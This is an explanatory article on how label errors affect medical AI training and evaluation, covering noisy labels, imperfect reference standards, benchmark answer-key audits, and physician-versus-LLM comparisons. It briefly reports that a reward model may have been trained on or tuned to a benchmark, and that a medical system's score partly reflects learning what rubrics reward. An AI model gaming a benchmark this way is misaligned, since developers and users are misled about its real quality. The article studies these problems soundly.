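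To isolate the effect of label quality, researchers need to train the same model on the same images with different labels. Hekler, Kather and colleagues did this in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (2020), using 804 photographs of melanomas and harmless moles. One set of labels came from biopsies, and the other from the majority vote of about 21 dermatologists per photograph. The table shows the model's accuracy on 384 of the photographs, which the team held out of training in turn.

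| Training labels | Tested against dermatologists | Tested against biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsies | 64.5% | 73.8% |

Better training labels raised the model's accuracy, measured against biopsies, by nearly ten percentage points. The dermatologists' majority vote was right for 250 of the 384 photographs (65.1%), and the model trained on their labels was almost exactly as accurate, which is what the imitation ceiling predicts.

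The first row suggests why. The model and the dermatologists were each right about 65% of the time, so if their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 54% of the photographs, but they agreed on 75%. Some photographs are probably hard for everyone, which would account for part of the difference, but the biopsy-trained model agreed with the dermatologists much less often. A vote of 21 people had already removed most of the independent errors, so those that remained were largely errors the dermatologists shared, which the model could learn.

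The experiment was small and used a single network design. Every lesion had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy, so the photographs were harder to classify than those in ordinary practice. But the labels are the only change that plausibly explains the gap, so this experiment tests label quality better than the retinal study did.

### Random errors

Models can learn well even when a surprising number of their training labels are randomly wrong. Guan and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits, for which the right answers are known. A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of new digits. When they changed half the training labels to a random wrong digit, it misread 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it misread only 8.23%.

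The result makes sense because the correct label is still the most common one. When 80% of labels are wrong at random, 20% of the images of a seven are still labeled "seven", while each of the other nine digits gets about 9%. But based on how much information each label carries, 60,000 of these labels should be only as useful as about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels did as well. Guan and colleagues note that all this holds only if the errors are random.

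Medical data sets are usually smaller, and their categories are harder to tell apart. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) used 10,604 microscope slides of tissue from the gut, lung and colon. They kept the slides the same and randomly changed between 1% and 50% of the training labels. The table shows F1 scores for the best of three network designs. An F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of reported cases that are real, and 1 is perfect.

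| Labels changed | Coeliac disease | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.906 | 0.757 |
| 20% | 0.879 | 0.759 |
| 50% | 0.480 | 0.643 |

The coeliac slides had only two possible labels, so changing half the labels made them random, and no method could have learned from them. The lung slides had four possible labels, so the right one was still the most common even when half were wrong. The score fell anyway, perhaps because 2,550 slides were too few for the errors to cancel out.

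Marini and colleagues also trained models on labels that a program had extracted from pathologists' written reports. The program's mistakes were rare but not random, since it had most trouble with long, detailed reports. Models trained on its labels scored 0.915 on coeliac disease and 0.756 on lung cancer, about the same as models trained on labels that experts had assigned by hand. At error rates this low, paying experts to correct the last few percent of labels would have barely improved the models.

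### Errors that follow a pattern

Real labeling mistakes tend to fall on images that are easy to confuse. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared random errors with image-dependent ones on about 107,000 images of colon tissue in nine categories. The random errors were wrong labels picked by chance. The image-dependent errors were based on a trained network's confusions, so the wrong label usually looked plausible for that image.

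With 20% of labels wrong, ordinary training reached about 94% accuracy when the errors were random and 93% when they depended on the image. With 50% wrong, it reached 93.8% with random errors and 76.6% with image-dependent ones. Random errors spread the wrong half of the labels over eight incorrect categories, about 6% each. Image-dependent errors can put most of that half on a single similar tissue, making that wrong label nearly as common as the correct one.

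Those figures are for the best moment in training. By the end, accuracy had fallen to between 52% and 57% with both kinds of error, because the network had memorized the wrong labels. Stopping early prevented this, and the researchers didn't need correct labels to know when to stop. When they stopped at the point where the model best predicted a separate set of equally noisy labels, it scored 93.0% and 76.3%, almost as high as its peak.

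Ma and colleagues also tested ten methods designed for learning from noisy labels. Several worked well on the artificial errors. They then tested the methods on retinal photographs labelled by community health workers, using an expert consensus as the correct answers. With the same stopping rule, ordinary training scored 59.4% and all ten methods scored lower, from 36.9% to 55.1%. Many of these methods discard labels to which the model assigns a low probability. In medical data, such a label is often correct and marks a rare and serious condition, so the methods discarded the examples that the model most needed. Success on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle people's errors.

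Systematic errors also did more harm than random ones in a study of heart ultrasound. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) took 500 images in which people had outlined parts of the heart, and added errors to some of the outlines. Random errors could affect any part, while systematic errors always affected the same part in the same way, for example by leaving some of the left ventricle unmarked. Random errors had little effect on the trained model, and it still performed reasonably well with systematic errors until they affected more than half the images.

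Islam and colleagues then tried to repair suspicious outlines during training by replacing them with the model's own predictions. When one image in eight had the incomplete ventricle, the repair raised the spoiled outlines' overlap with the true ones from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. When half the images had it, the overlap rose only to 0.69, evidently because the model had learned the mistake and repeated it in its predictions.

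### When a pattern does less harm

Systematic errors are not always worse than random ones. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) had a general medical image model label three sets of images and trained smaller networks on its labels. They compared these labels with correct ones that they had randomly corrupted at the same rate. The image model's errors lowered the AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 more than random errors did on cancer pathology, and by 0.08 to 0.20 more on skin lesions. On chest X-rays, they lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04 less.

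The X-rays had 15 possible labels, many of which tend to occur together. The image model was poor at telling one lung disease from another but could often tell an abnormal X-ray from a normal one. A wrong diagnosis on an abnormal X-ray therefore still carried some information, unlike a random error.

Something similar may explain a result from epilepsy research. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) used recordings of the brain's magnetic field in which annotators had marked the brief spikes typical of the disease. Refining the annotations changed the labels of 37% of the short segments, but retraining on the new labels didn't improve the model. Randomly corrupting 37% of the labels made it much worse. The researchers concluded that the annotators' errors were not random and often involved signals that resembled real spikes. A model trained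 on such errors may still learn something roughly right. Or the refined labels may have been no more accurate than the originals.

### When cheap labels stop helping

Xu and colleagues also asked how many expert labels a developer needs before cheap ones become a liability. Suppose that a model trained on $n$ expert labels has an avoidable error of $\alpha n^{-\beta}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows, and that a model trained on a flood of cheap labels has an avoidable error of $\delta$, which doesn't shrink because it comes from the labeller's systematic mistakes. The two are equal when

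$$n^* = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\delta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the crossover comes at 100 expert labels. Halving the labeller's systematic error moves it to 400.

In their experiments, the crossover came at about 100 expert labels for pathology, between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. Adding the image model's labels helped below that point, but above it lowered the AUC by as much as 0.10, 0.14 and 0.08, respectively. Larger students had the same problem. On pathology, six networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters all scored between 0.841 and 0.865 when the image model's labels dominated. In OpenAI's experiments with language models, by contrast, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, perhaps because they had already learned much more about the task during pretraining.

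Labels from people without medical training can also help. In *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels*, adding three such annotators to a project with one medical annotator raised the model's score by 5.8%, while adding a second medical annotator instead raised it by 9.2%. Once the project had two medical annotators, adding two untrained ones raised the score by only 1.8%, compared with 6.9% for adding a third medical annotator.

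The order in which a model sees the labels also matters. *Good Enough?* (2025) kept the network design the same and varied the quality of the outlines it learned from, across four sets of medical images. Good labels were essential when the model was used without fine-tuning. When it was first trained on noisy labels and then fine-tuned on good ones, the quality of the first set made little consistent difference. The researchers suspect that the early training teaches general anatomy and the later training supplies the detail.

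Developers rarely know in advance whether cheap labels will help their model. Xu and colleagues propose a check that needs only 10 to 50 extra images with expert labels. On these images, the developer compares a model trained only on expert labels with the cheap labeller, and adds the cheap labels only if the labeller does better. This rule correctly predicted whether the cheap labels would help in 39 of 42 settings.

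## How errors in the reference standard hide a model better than its graders

A perfect model disagrees with its graders only when they are wrong. If the graders' answers are the reference standard, each of those disagreements counts as the model's mistake. How far a model's score falls depends on how accurate the graders are, how common the condition is, and whether the model makes the same errors as they do.

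### One panel and four models

Suppose a panel of doctors examines 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. The panel has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it finds 160 of the ill patients, misses 40, and wrongly reports illness in 40 of the 800 healthy ones. Researchers who have only the panel's verdicts will count 200 patients as ill, which is the correct total, but 40 of those patients are healthy.

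A perfect model reports illness in exactly the 200 patients who have it. It agrees with 160 of the panel's 200 positive verdicts, so its sensitivity appears to be 80%. It also agrees on 760 of the 800 patients the panel cleared, so its specificity appears to be 95%. A model that has learned to repeat all the panel's verdicts, including the wrong ones, appears to score 100% on both.

The perfect model's apparent figures match the panel's true ones only because the panel made 40 errors of each kind. If 100 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same panel would find 80 of them and raise 45 false alarms. The perfect model's apparent sensitivity would then be 80/125, or 64%. It falls further as the disease gets rarer, because a larger share of the panel's positive diagnoses are false alarms that the model correctly avoids.

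Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives general formulas. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients who are ill, $S$ and $C$ the panel's sensitivity and specificity, and $s$ and $c$ the model's. Then

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{\pi S s + (1-\pi)(1-C)(1-c)}{\pi S + (1-\pi)(1-C)}$$

$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{\pi (1-S)(1-s) + (1-\pi)\,C c}{\pi (1-S) + (1-\pi)\,C}$$

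The first formula divides the share of patients that both the panel and the model call ill, rightly or wrongly, by the share that the panel calls ill. The second does the same for patients they call healthy.

A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 180 of the 200 ill patients, 20 more than the panel. But measured against the panel's labels, its sensitivity is only (144 + 4)/200, or 74%, and its specificity is (4 + 684)/800, or 86%.

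These formulas assume that the model's errors are independent of the panel's. If they are not, let $k_1$ be the amount by which the share of ill patients that both call ill exceeds $Ss$, and let $k_0$ be the corresponding excess among healthy patients. Both numerators then grow by $\pi k_1 + (1-\pi)k_0$, while the denominators stay the same. Shared errors therefore raise both apparent figures. Suppose another model is also right 90% of the time, but the panel also missed all 20 of the ill patients this model misses, and the model's 80 false alarms include all 40 of the panel's.

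| Model | True sensitivity and specificity | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 80%, 95% |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 90%, 90% | 74%, 86% |
| 90% accurate, shares the panel's errors | 90%, 90% | 100%, 92.5% |
| Copy of the panel | 80%, 95% | 100%, 100% |

The order is almost the reverse of the true one. Less extreme overlap can also distort measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects only half of all infections. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 96% if its results correlate at 0.4 with the reference's among infected patients.

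Researchers who know the panel's accuracy can reverse the formulas to recover the model's true sensitivity and specificity, both 90%, from the measured 74% and 86%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that this correction works well when errors are independent and fails when they are not. In the example, if the model and the panel both called 160 patients ill instead of the expected 148, the corrected sensitivity would be a believable but wrong 98%. For the copy of the panel, it would be an impossible 127%, which would at least alert the researchers to a problem.

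### Rechecking the disagreements

One remedy is to recheck the cases where the model and the graders disagree. Wang, Han and colleagues did this in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2024), using 736,083 retinal photographs from Lifeline Express, a Chinese screening programme for diabetic eye disease. An earlier version of their model had a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 98.5% in laboratory tests. Measured against the programme's graders, sensitivity was 79.6% and specificity was 91.6%.

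Two ophthalmologists re-examined random samples of the photographs on which the graders and the model disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and a senior colleague decided where the two differed. The graders were wrong about 560 of 880 photographs in which only they had reported disease, and about 140 of 2,710 in which only the model had. They had often mistaken signs of severe short-sightedness for diabetic damage, and had overlooked the marks of earlier laser treatment.

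When Wang and colleagues applied these error rates to all the disagreements, the model's estimated sensitivity rose to 92.1%. Only about 1.2% of the labels were wrong, but the graders had reported disease in just 6% of the photographs, and about 13% of those reports were wrong. Specificity rose only to 92.1%, so the model was wrong in most of its apparent false alarms.

The new figures still assume that the model and the graders were right whenever they agreed. The researchers checked 200 photographs that both had called diseased and found that five (2.5%) were misclassified. They also checked 1,000 that both had cleared and found that one (0.1%) was misclassified. They considered these error rates too low to matter much. Applying them to the whole data set would reduce the sensitivity to about 90.5%.

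However, one error in 1,000 is a very imprecise estimate, and the model and graders had both cleared more than 632,000 photographs. If the true rate were 0.5%, which the sample can't rule out, sensitivity would be about 85%. The large improvement over 79.6% is probably real, but its size depends on cases the researchers barely checked.

Rechecking only disagreements can raise a model's agreement with the reference but can't lower it, because the cases where they already agree are left unchanged. The FDA points out in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests that even settling disagreements by tossing a coin would improve the apparent result.

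The agency gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect older one disagree on nine, and a perfect third test agrees with the new one on eight of them. If researchers correct the older test's results for those eight, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 45/46, or 98%. Its true sensitivity is 44/51, or 86%, because both tests missed the same six patients and gave a false positive for the same patient.

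In the example of the 1,000 patients, if a perfect judge settled every disagreement, the model with independent errors would have apparent figures of 92% and 90.5%, close to the true 90%. The equally accurate model that shares the panel's errors would get 100% and 95%. The copy of the panel would keep its perfect score, because there would be nothing to recheck.

The FDA therefore advises researchers to report the original results rather than revise them in this way. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a recent evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, follows this practice. A third test matched the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers didn't reclassify any results.

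### Wrong answer keys in language-model benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks have the same problem, and several audits in 2026 tried to measure it. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit of 15 benchmarks that removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% for a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% for MedAraBench, a medical test. For about half of the removed questions, at least two judges said the official answer was wrong.

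Like rechecking only disagreements, the audit couldn't detect faults in questions that all the selected models had answered "correctly". The report also cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors. Accounting for these errors can change how models rank in the worst-affected subjects.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which better models do worse. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. For each question, they modelled the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ gives the official answer as

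$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability approaches $c$ for very weak models and $d$ for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with $d$ fixed at 1 and once at 0. They flagged the question if 0 fitted better, because this meant that stronger models tended to reject the official answer.

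They flagged 874 questions. An AI judge that combined several models' assessments rated the official answer wrong or debatable for 81% of these, compared with 3% of the others. But there were about 18,000 others, so 3% is still roughly 550 questions, not far short of the 700 or so that the method found. The official answer to one question, about business etiquette in Japan, was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

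Land and Bikel traced many of the errors to automatic rules for building the benchmarks and to uncorrected mistakes in older data sets. Other questions had no single best answer. Their method depends on strong models being right, so it would miss an error that strong models share with the answer key. It could also flag a correct answer that strong models consistently reject.

A wrong label is harder to define when the labels record preferences. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. The researchers selected the 450 most suspicious of 8,552 pairs, and an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked 191 of the human choices as wrong. At least two of three AI judges rejected 118 of them, and all three rejected only 38. The judges differed mainly in how strict they were. Some of the 191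 choices may be careless mistakes, but others may show that people wanted something different from what the AI judges preferred.

Human experts can check answers without relying on models' judgments, but this costs much more. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to each faulty question before a final decision. They revised 1,143 questions and set aside those they couldn't resolve.

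### Better references and what they cost

Researchers can avoid much of this expense by rechecking a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out how to combine the results. In their hypothetical example, a new test and an imperfect reference classify 3,000 specimens, giving four combinations of results. Researchers then use an error-free third test on 200 specimens from each combination.

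The error rate in each sample estimates the rate for its whole group. The new test's sensitivity had appeared to be 90%, but it turns out to be about 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. This estimate takes 800 of the expensive tests. The same precision would take about 1,450 without the imperfect reference.

The savings are smaller when the errors are rare but the group is huge, as in the Chinese screening data. Rechecking 10,000 of the photographs that both the model and the graders had cleared, instead of 1,000, would probably narrow the estimate of the model's sensitivity to within about a percentage point. Ophthalmologists would have to do a lot of work and would find almost nothing wrong. They would also have to work without seeing the earlier verdicts, and any errors they shared with the original graders would remain.

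An outside outcome, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness, can reveal these shared errors, but it costs more, takes longer and can also be wrong. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel of pathologists agreed completely on only 424 of 792 skin tumours, and on 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas. An imperfect outside reference can still be useful, because the correction formulas apply if its errors are unrelated to the model's and researchers know roughly how common they are.

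If no better reference is available, researchers can at least report how uncertain the existing one is. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, did this for models that choose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each case. The researchers used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all consistent with the rankings, instead of combining the rankings into one diagnosis. They then calculated how often a model's three suggestions included the most probable condition.

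In one case, the dermatologists' leading diagnoses were melanoma and haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. Two models suggested haemangioma, but only one also suggested melanoma. If the official diagnosis were haemangioma, both would get full marks. Under one version of the new method, the model that included melanoma scored 100% and the other 70%.

For at least a quarter of the cases, the leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain. A model's overall accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which plausible set of diagnoses the researchers used. When they also considered the second and third most likely conditions, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four models changed.

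The method requires several opinions per case and an assumption about how much to trust the dermatologists, so Stutz and colleagues reported results for a range of assumptions. It also treats the dermatologists' opinions as independent. If they all overlook the same condition, the method will give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Latent class models, such as Dawid and Skene's, are the cheapest remedy because they need no new examinations. But their estimates are much harder to determine if they allow for correlated errors. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains why, using an example with three yes/no tests, which could equally be a model and two graders. If each pair's errors can be correlated, there are 13 unknowns (the frequency of the disease, six error rates and six correlations), but the results provide only seven independent numbers.

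Researchers therefore have to assume some of the answers. The FDA warns that different latent class models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of accuracy, and it recommends reporting a range of these estimates.

### Choosing the model that copies

Developers use test scores to decide which data to train on, when to stop training and which version to release. An imperfect reference does limited harm to these decisions if the models' errors are independent of it. In that case, the formulas for apparent sensitivity and specificity imply that

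$$s' + c' - 1 = (P_+ + P_- - 1)(s + c - 1)$$

where $s'$ and $c'$ are a model's apparent sensitivity and specificity, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the shares of the panel's positive and negative verdicts that are right. The factor $P_+ + P_- - 1$ is the same for every model, and in the example it is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.75. Ranking models by the sum of their sensitivity and specificity therefore gives the right order, although the differences look a quarter smaller than they are.

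When one model shares the reference standard's errors and another doesn't, the less accurate model can score higher. In simulations comparing two tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the differences in sensitivity and specificity only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This is likely when developers compare a model trained on graders' labels with one trained in another way. It also fits Hekler and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, in which the model that scored higher depended on whether the answer key came from dermatologists' votes or biopsies.

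Selection can also undo progress within a single training run. Suppose the copy of the panel learns to recognise ten of the 40 ill patients whom the panel missed. It is now a better model, but its apparent specificity falls from 100% to 98.75%. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will discard the improvement. Over many such choices, this favours models that imitate the graders' errors, even if the training method would have let them do better.

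Reducing divided opinions to a single label creates a similar bias. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that this favours models that match the final label over models that express realistic uncertainty. If six in ten doctors think a patient is ill, a model that gives illness a probability of 60% describes their opinion accurately, but a model that gives 100% will score better against the label "ill".

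Land and Bikel found a possible case of this kind of selection among reward models. On the preference questions that appeared to be mislabelled, the high-scoring Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the official answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the questions or their sources, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The response data can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one its benchmark score would overstate its judgement.

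Developers can guard against this by reserving a small, carefully checked set of cases for choosing between models, much as Krause's team did with adjudicated photographs. The set has to include cases on which the models and the original graders agreed. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which describes a corrected test of whether models can identify a word's meaning in a sentence, suggests a further check. A model that has memorised the old answer key will keep giving the old wrong answers, so correcting the key should lower its accuracy on the questions whose answers changed.

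## Experts and models answering the same questions

An answer key works for a diagnosis or a multiple-choice question, but not for a full written reply to a clinician. In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests such replies. ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored physicians on it, and physicians are the people who would otherwise write the demonstrations.

The test has 525 cases, selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a model about patient care, medical documents or research. For each case, physicians wrote a rubric of criteria worth positive or negative points. GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, checks an answer against each criterion, and the score is the net points earned divided by the positive points available. An answer that earns 7 of 10 available points but loses 4 for dangerous advice scores 30%. Answers also lose about 2.9 percentage points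 for every thousand characters beyond 2,000.

The physicians answered cases in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder reported these results:

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (GPT-5.4 in a clinical workspace) | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

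OpenAI published no margins of error. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, ran their own medical system on the same cases and estimated the uncertainty in its score at about 2.3 points. If the other scores are about as uncertain, the basic model's 4.4-point lead over the physicians could be partly luck, but the clinical version's 15.3-point lead is too large for that.

### What the scores depend on

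OpenAI made the test, the grader and the winning product. Models tend to give higher grades to answers from their own family, and OpenAI hasn't released its product's answers, so nobody outside the company can regrade them. Cruz and Rey-Blanco regraded their own system's answers, which got 62.7 from GPT-5.4 and 65.9 from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, GPT-5.4's score rose by about one point and Gemini's fell by about two. These differences are small compared with the clinical version's lead, but not with the basic model's.

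The choice of cases probably put the models at a disadvantage. About a third came from physicians trying to expose models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they would in an even sample. Nothing suggests that anyone chose cases for being hard for physicians. The scores are therefore a poor guide to everyday performance, and the models might have led physicians by more on ordinary questions.

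A model's score also depends on how much help it gets. Cruz and Rey-Blanco built their system mainly around Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had only tied with the physicians. They added medical search tools, instructions for three specialties, safety checks and a length limit, and the system outscored the physicians by 19 points without further training of the model. But they revised it many times while testing it on the same 525 cases, so some of the gain must come from learning what the rubrics reward. Physicians who could revise their answers in the same way would probably score higher too. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for the company that sells the system.

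In June 2026, OpenAI reported a later comparison graded by its panel of physicians instead of by a model. The panel rated answers from a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those that other physicians had written without AI. It found that the model missed warning signs, or failed to ask for information it needed, less often than the physicians did. OpenAI still ran the comparison itself, and it did not report whether the panel could tell which answers came from a model.

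### Losing by their own criteria

Physicians scored lower than a model on criteria that other physicians had written and reviewed. This can happen even if the criteria are right and the physicians who wrote them are not unusually good doctors.

Suppose a good answer should cover ten points, and a physician writing alone thinks of each one half the time. Three such physicians writing a rubric together will list between eight and nine of the ten on average, if they forget points independently of each other. A fourth physician of the same skill, answering alone, will cover only about half the list, because the rubric combines what three people thought of and the answer contains only what one person remembered to say.

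The best of these models, with a score of 59, still missed about two fifths of the available points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco examined the cases in which their system scored zero and attributed 63% of them to missing knowledge, such as a change in the guidance on preventing heart infections. Physicians as a group could therefore still teach these models something, even though one physician's answer would have been a poor demonstration overall.

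However, the rubrics limit what the test can detect. A model gets no credit for a correct point that none of the physicians thought of, and it loses credit for contradicting a mistake they shared.

### Physicians with a model to consult

Experts who write worse answers than a model might write better ones with its help. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources, and they had an hour for up to six cases drawn from real patients. The cases had never been public, so the model could not have been trained on them. Graders who didn't know the source of an answer gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

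The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. The physicians who had it could have scored considerably higher by copying its answers, but they either asked it less effective questions or didn't take its advice.

The result for the model alone is less certain than the comparison between the two groups. It comes from three runs on six cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined, and the confidence interval for the model's lead over unaided physicians runs from 2 to 30 points. The model also worked from written cases, so it did not have to question or examine a patient.

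Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases to test whether a better procedure would help. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the clinician, then compare the two analyses and criticise both. Of the 70 clinicians, those who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who gave their own opinion first averaged 75%, then 82% after revising it. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group.

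The procedure removed most of the disadvantage of involving a physician, but the resulting team was no better than the model. After clinicians read the model's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The clinicians' answers also influenced the model's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first, and 48% of the time when it had been given the clinician's answer and told to disregard it. This suggests that a developer who wants a model's independent answer should ask for it before showing the model a person's.

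Assistance helps in some kinds of work. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 physicians, used cases about how to treat patients. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that the evidence is stronger for detection tasks. In one large trial of breast screening, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women. In detection tasks, the system directs the reader to something in an image, which is easier to check than a suggested diagnosis in a complicated case.

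### Correcting a draft

Experts can make demonstrations by editing a model's draft, which saves time and seems to combine the model's thoroughness with the expert's knowledge. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine ophthalmologists in India and 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Two other doctors then rated each answer without knowing which method had produced it.

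| | Written from scratch | Edited directly | Edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time (seconds) | 52 | 28 | 46 |
| Drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The doctors rated both kinds of edited answer as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the ones written from scratch. But the doctors who wrote from scratch typed only a sentence or two, so their answers show what they would write in under a minute rather than everything they know. Several also thought short answers serve patients better.

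Sharma and colleagues did not have anyone rate the unedited drafts, so the study can't show whether the editing improved them. Three quarters of the directly edited answers were GPT-4o's own words, so a developer who trained on them would be training mostly on model output that a doctor had approved.

Most of the human knowledge is in the changes that the doctors did make. They corrected one draft's claim that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation, and another's instruction to fast for six hours when two would be enough. They also added details about local practice. But they kept some advice they wouldn't have given themselves. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the model's one week because it was "not completely wrong".

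### The case for leaving the physician out

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued that adding a physician to a superior AI is likely to worsen its performance. They predicted that AI would be ready to work alone on some medical tasks by 2030. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), an important part of their evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

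This pattern can arise even if the experts' reviewing skill stays the same. Suppose a physician who reviews a model's answers corrects 40% of the wrong ones but also changes 10% of the right ones to wrong ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, the review fixes 16 errors per 100 answers and creates six, which raises accuracy to 70%. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same review fixes four errors and creates nine, which lowers accuracy to 85%. The review stops helping once the model's accuracy reaches 80%. The same applies to demonstrations that experts make by correcting a model's drafts.

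The break-even point depends on how well the reviewer tells right answers from wrong ones, and a better procedure might help the reviewer do this. In Everett's trial, the clinicians and the model scored similarly. Emanuel and colleagues also exclude radiology from their argument because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

Much of the essay's evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. In one study it cites, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 16% of a subset. In another, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, on the grounds that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Newer models have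 since replaced several of the models the essay relies on, too. One of the essay's four authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the essay criticises, accepts that AI will often do better when someone has already assembled the facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But he objects that patients often don't know which facts matter. In an Oxford study, AI did much worse when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written summary. In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that those laypeople were describing someone else's illness. They cite instead a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned the patients. The physicians' treatment recommendations were worse than the AI's, even though the physicians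 could read the AI's first.

That study is better evidence than another set of written cases. It also weakens the idea that developers can get better demonstrations simply by showing experts a model's answer first. But an accuracy score cannot settle Wachter's other point, that physicians do more than choose diagnoses and treatments.

### From writing answers to writing criteria

In 2023, Meta moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing them when it found that its Llama 2 model often wrote as well as they did. OpenAI now uses physicians mainly as reviewers. More than 260 physicians from 60 countries have assessed over 700,000 example answers, describing what a good answer would do and where the model's answer falls short. OpenAI turns this feedback into rubrics and other criteria for evaluating its models.

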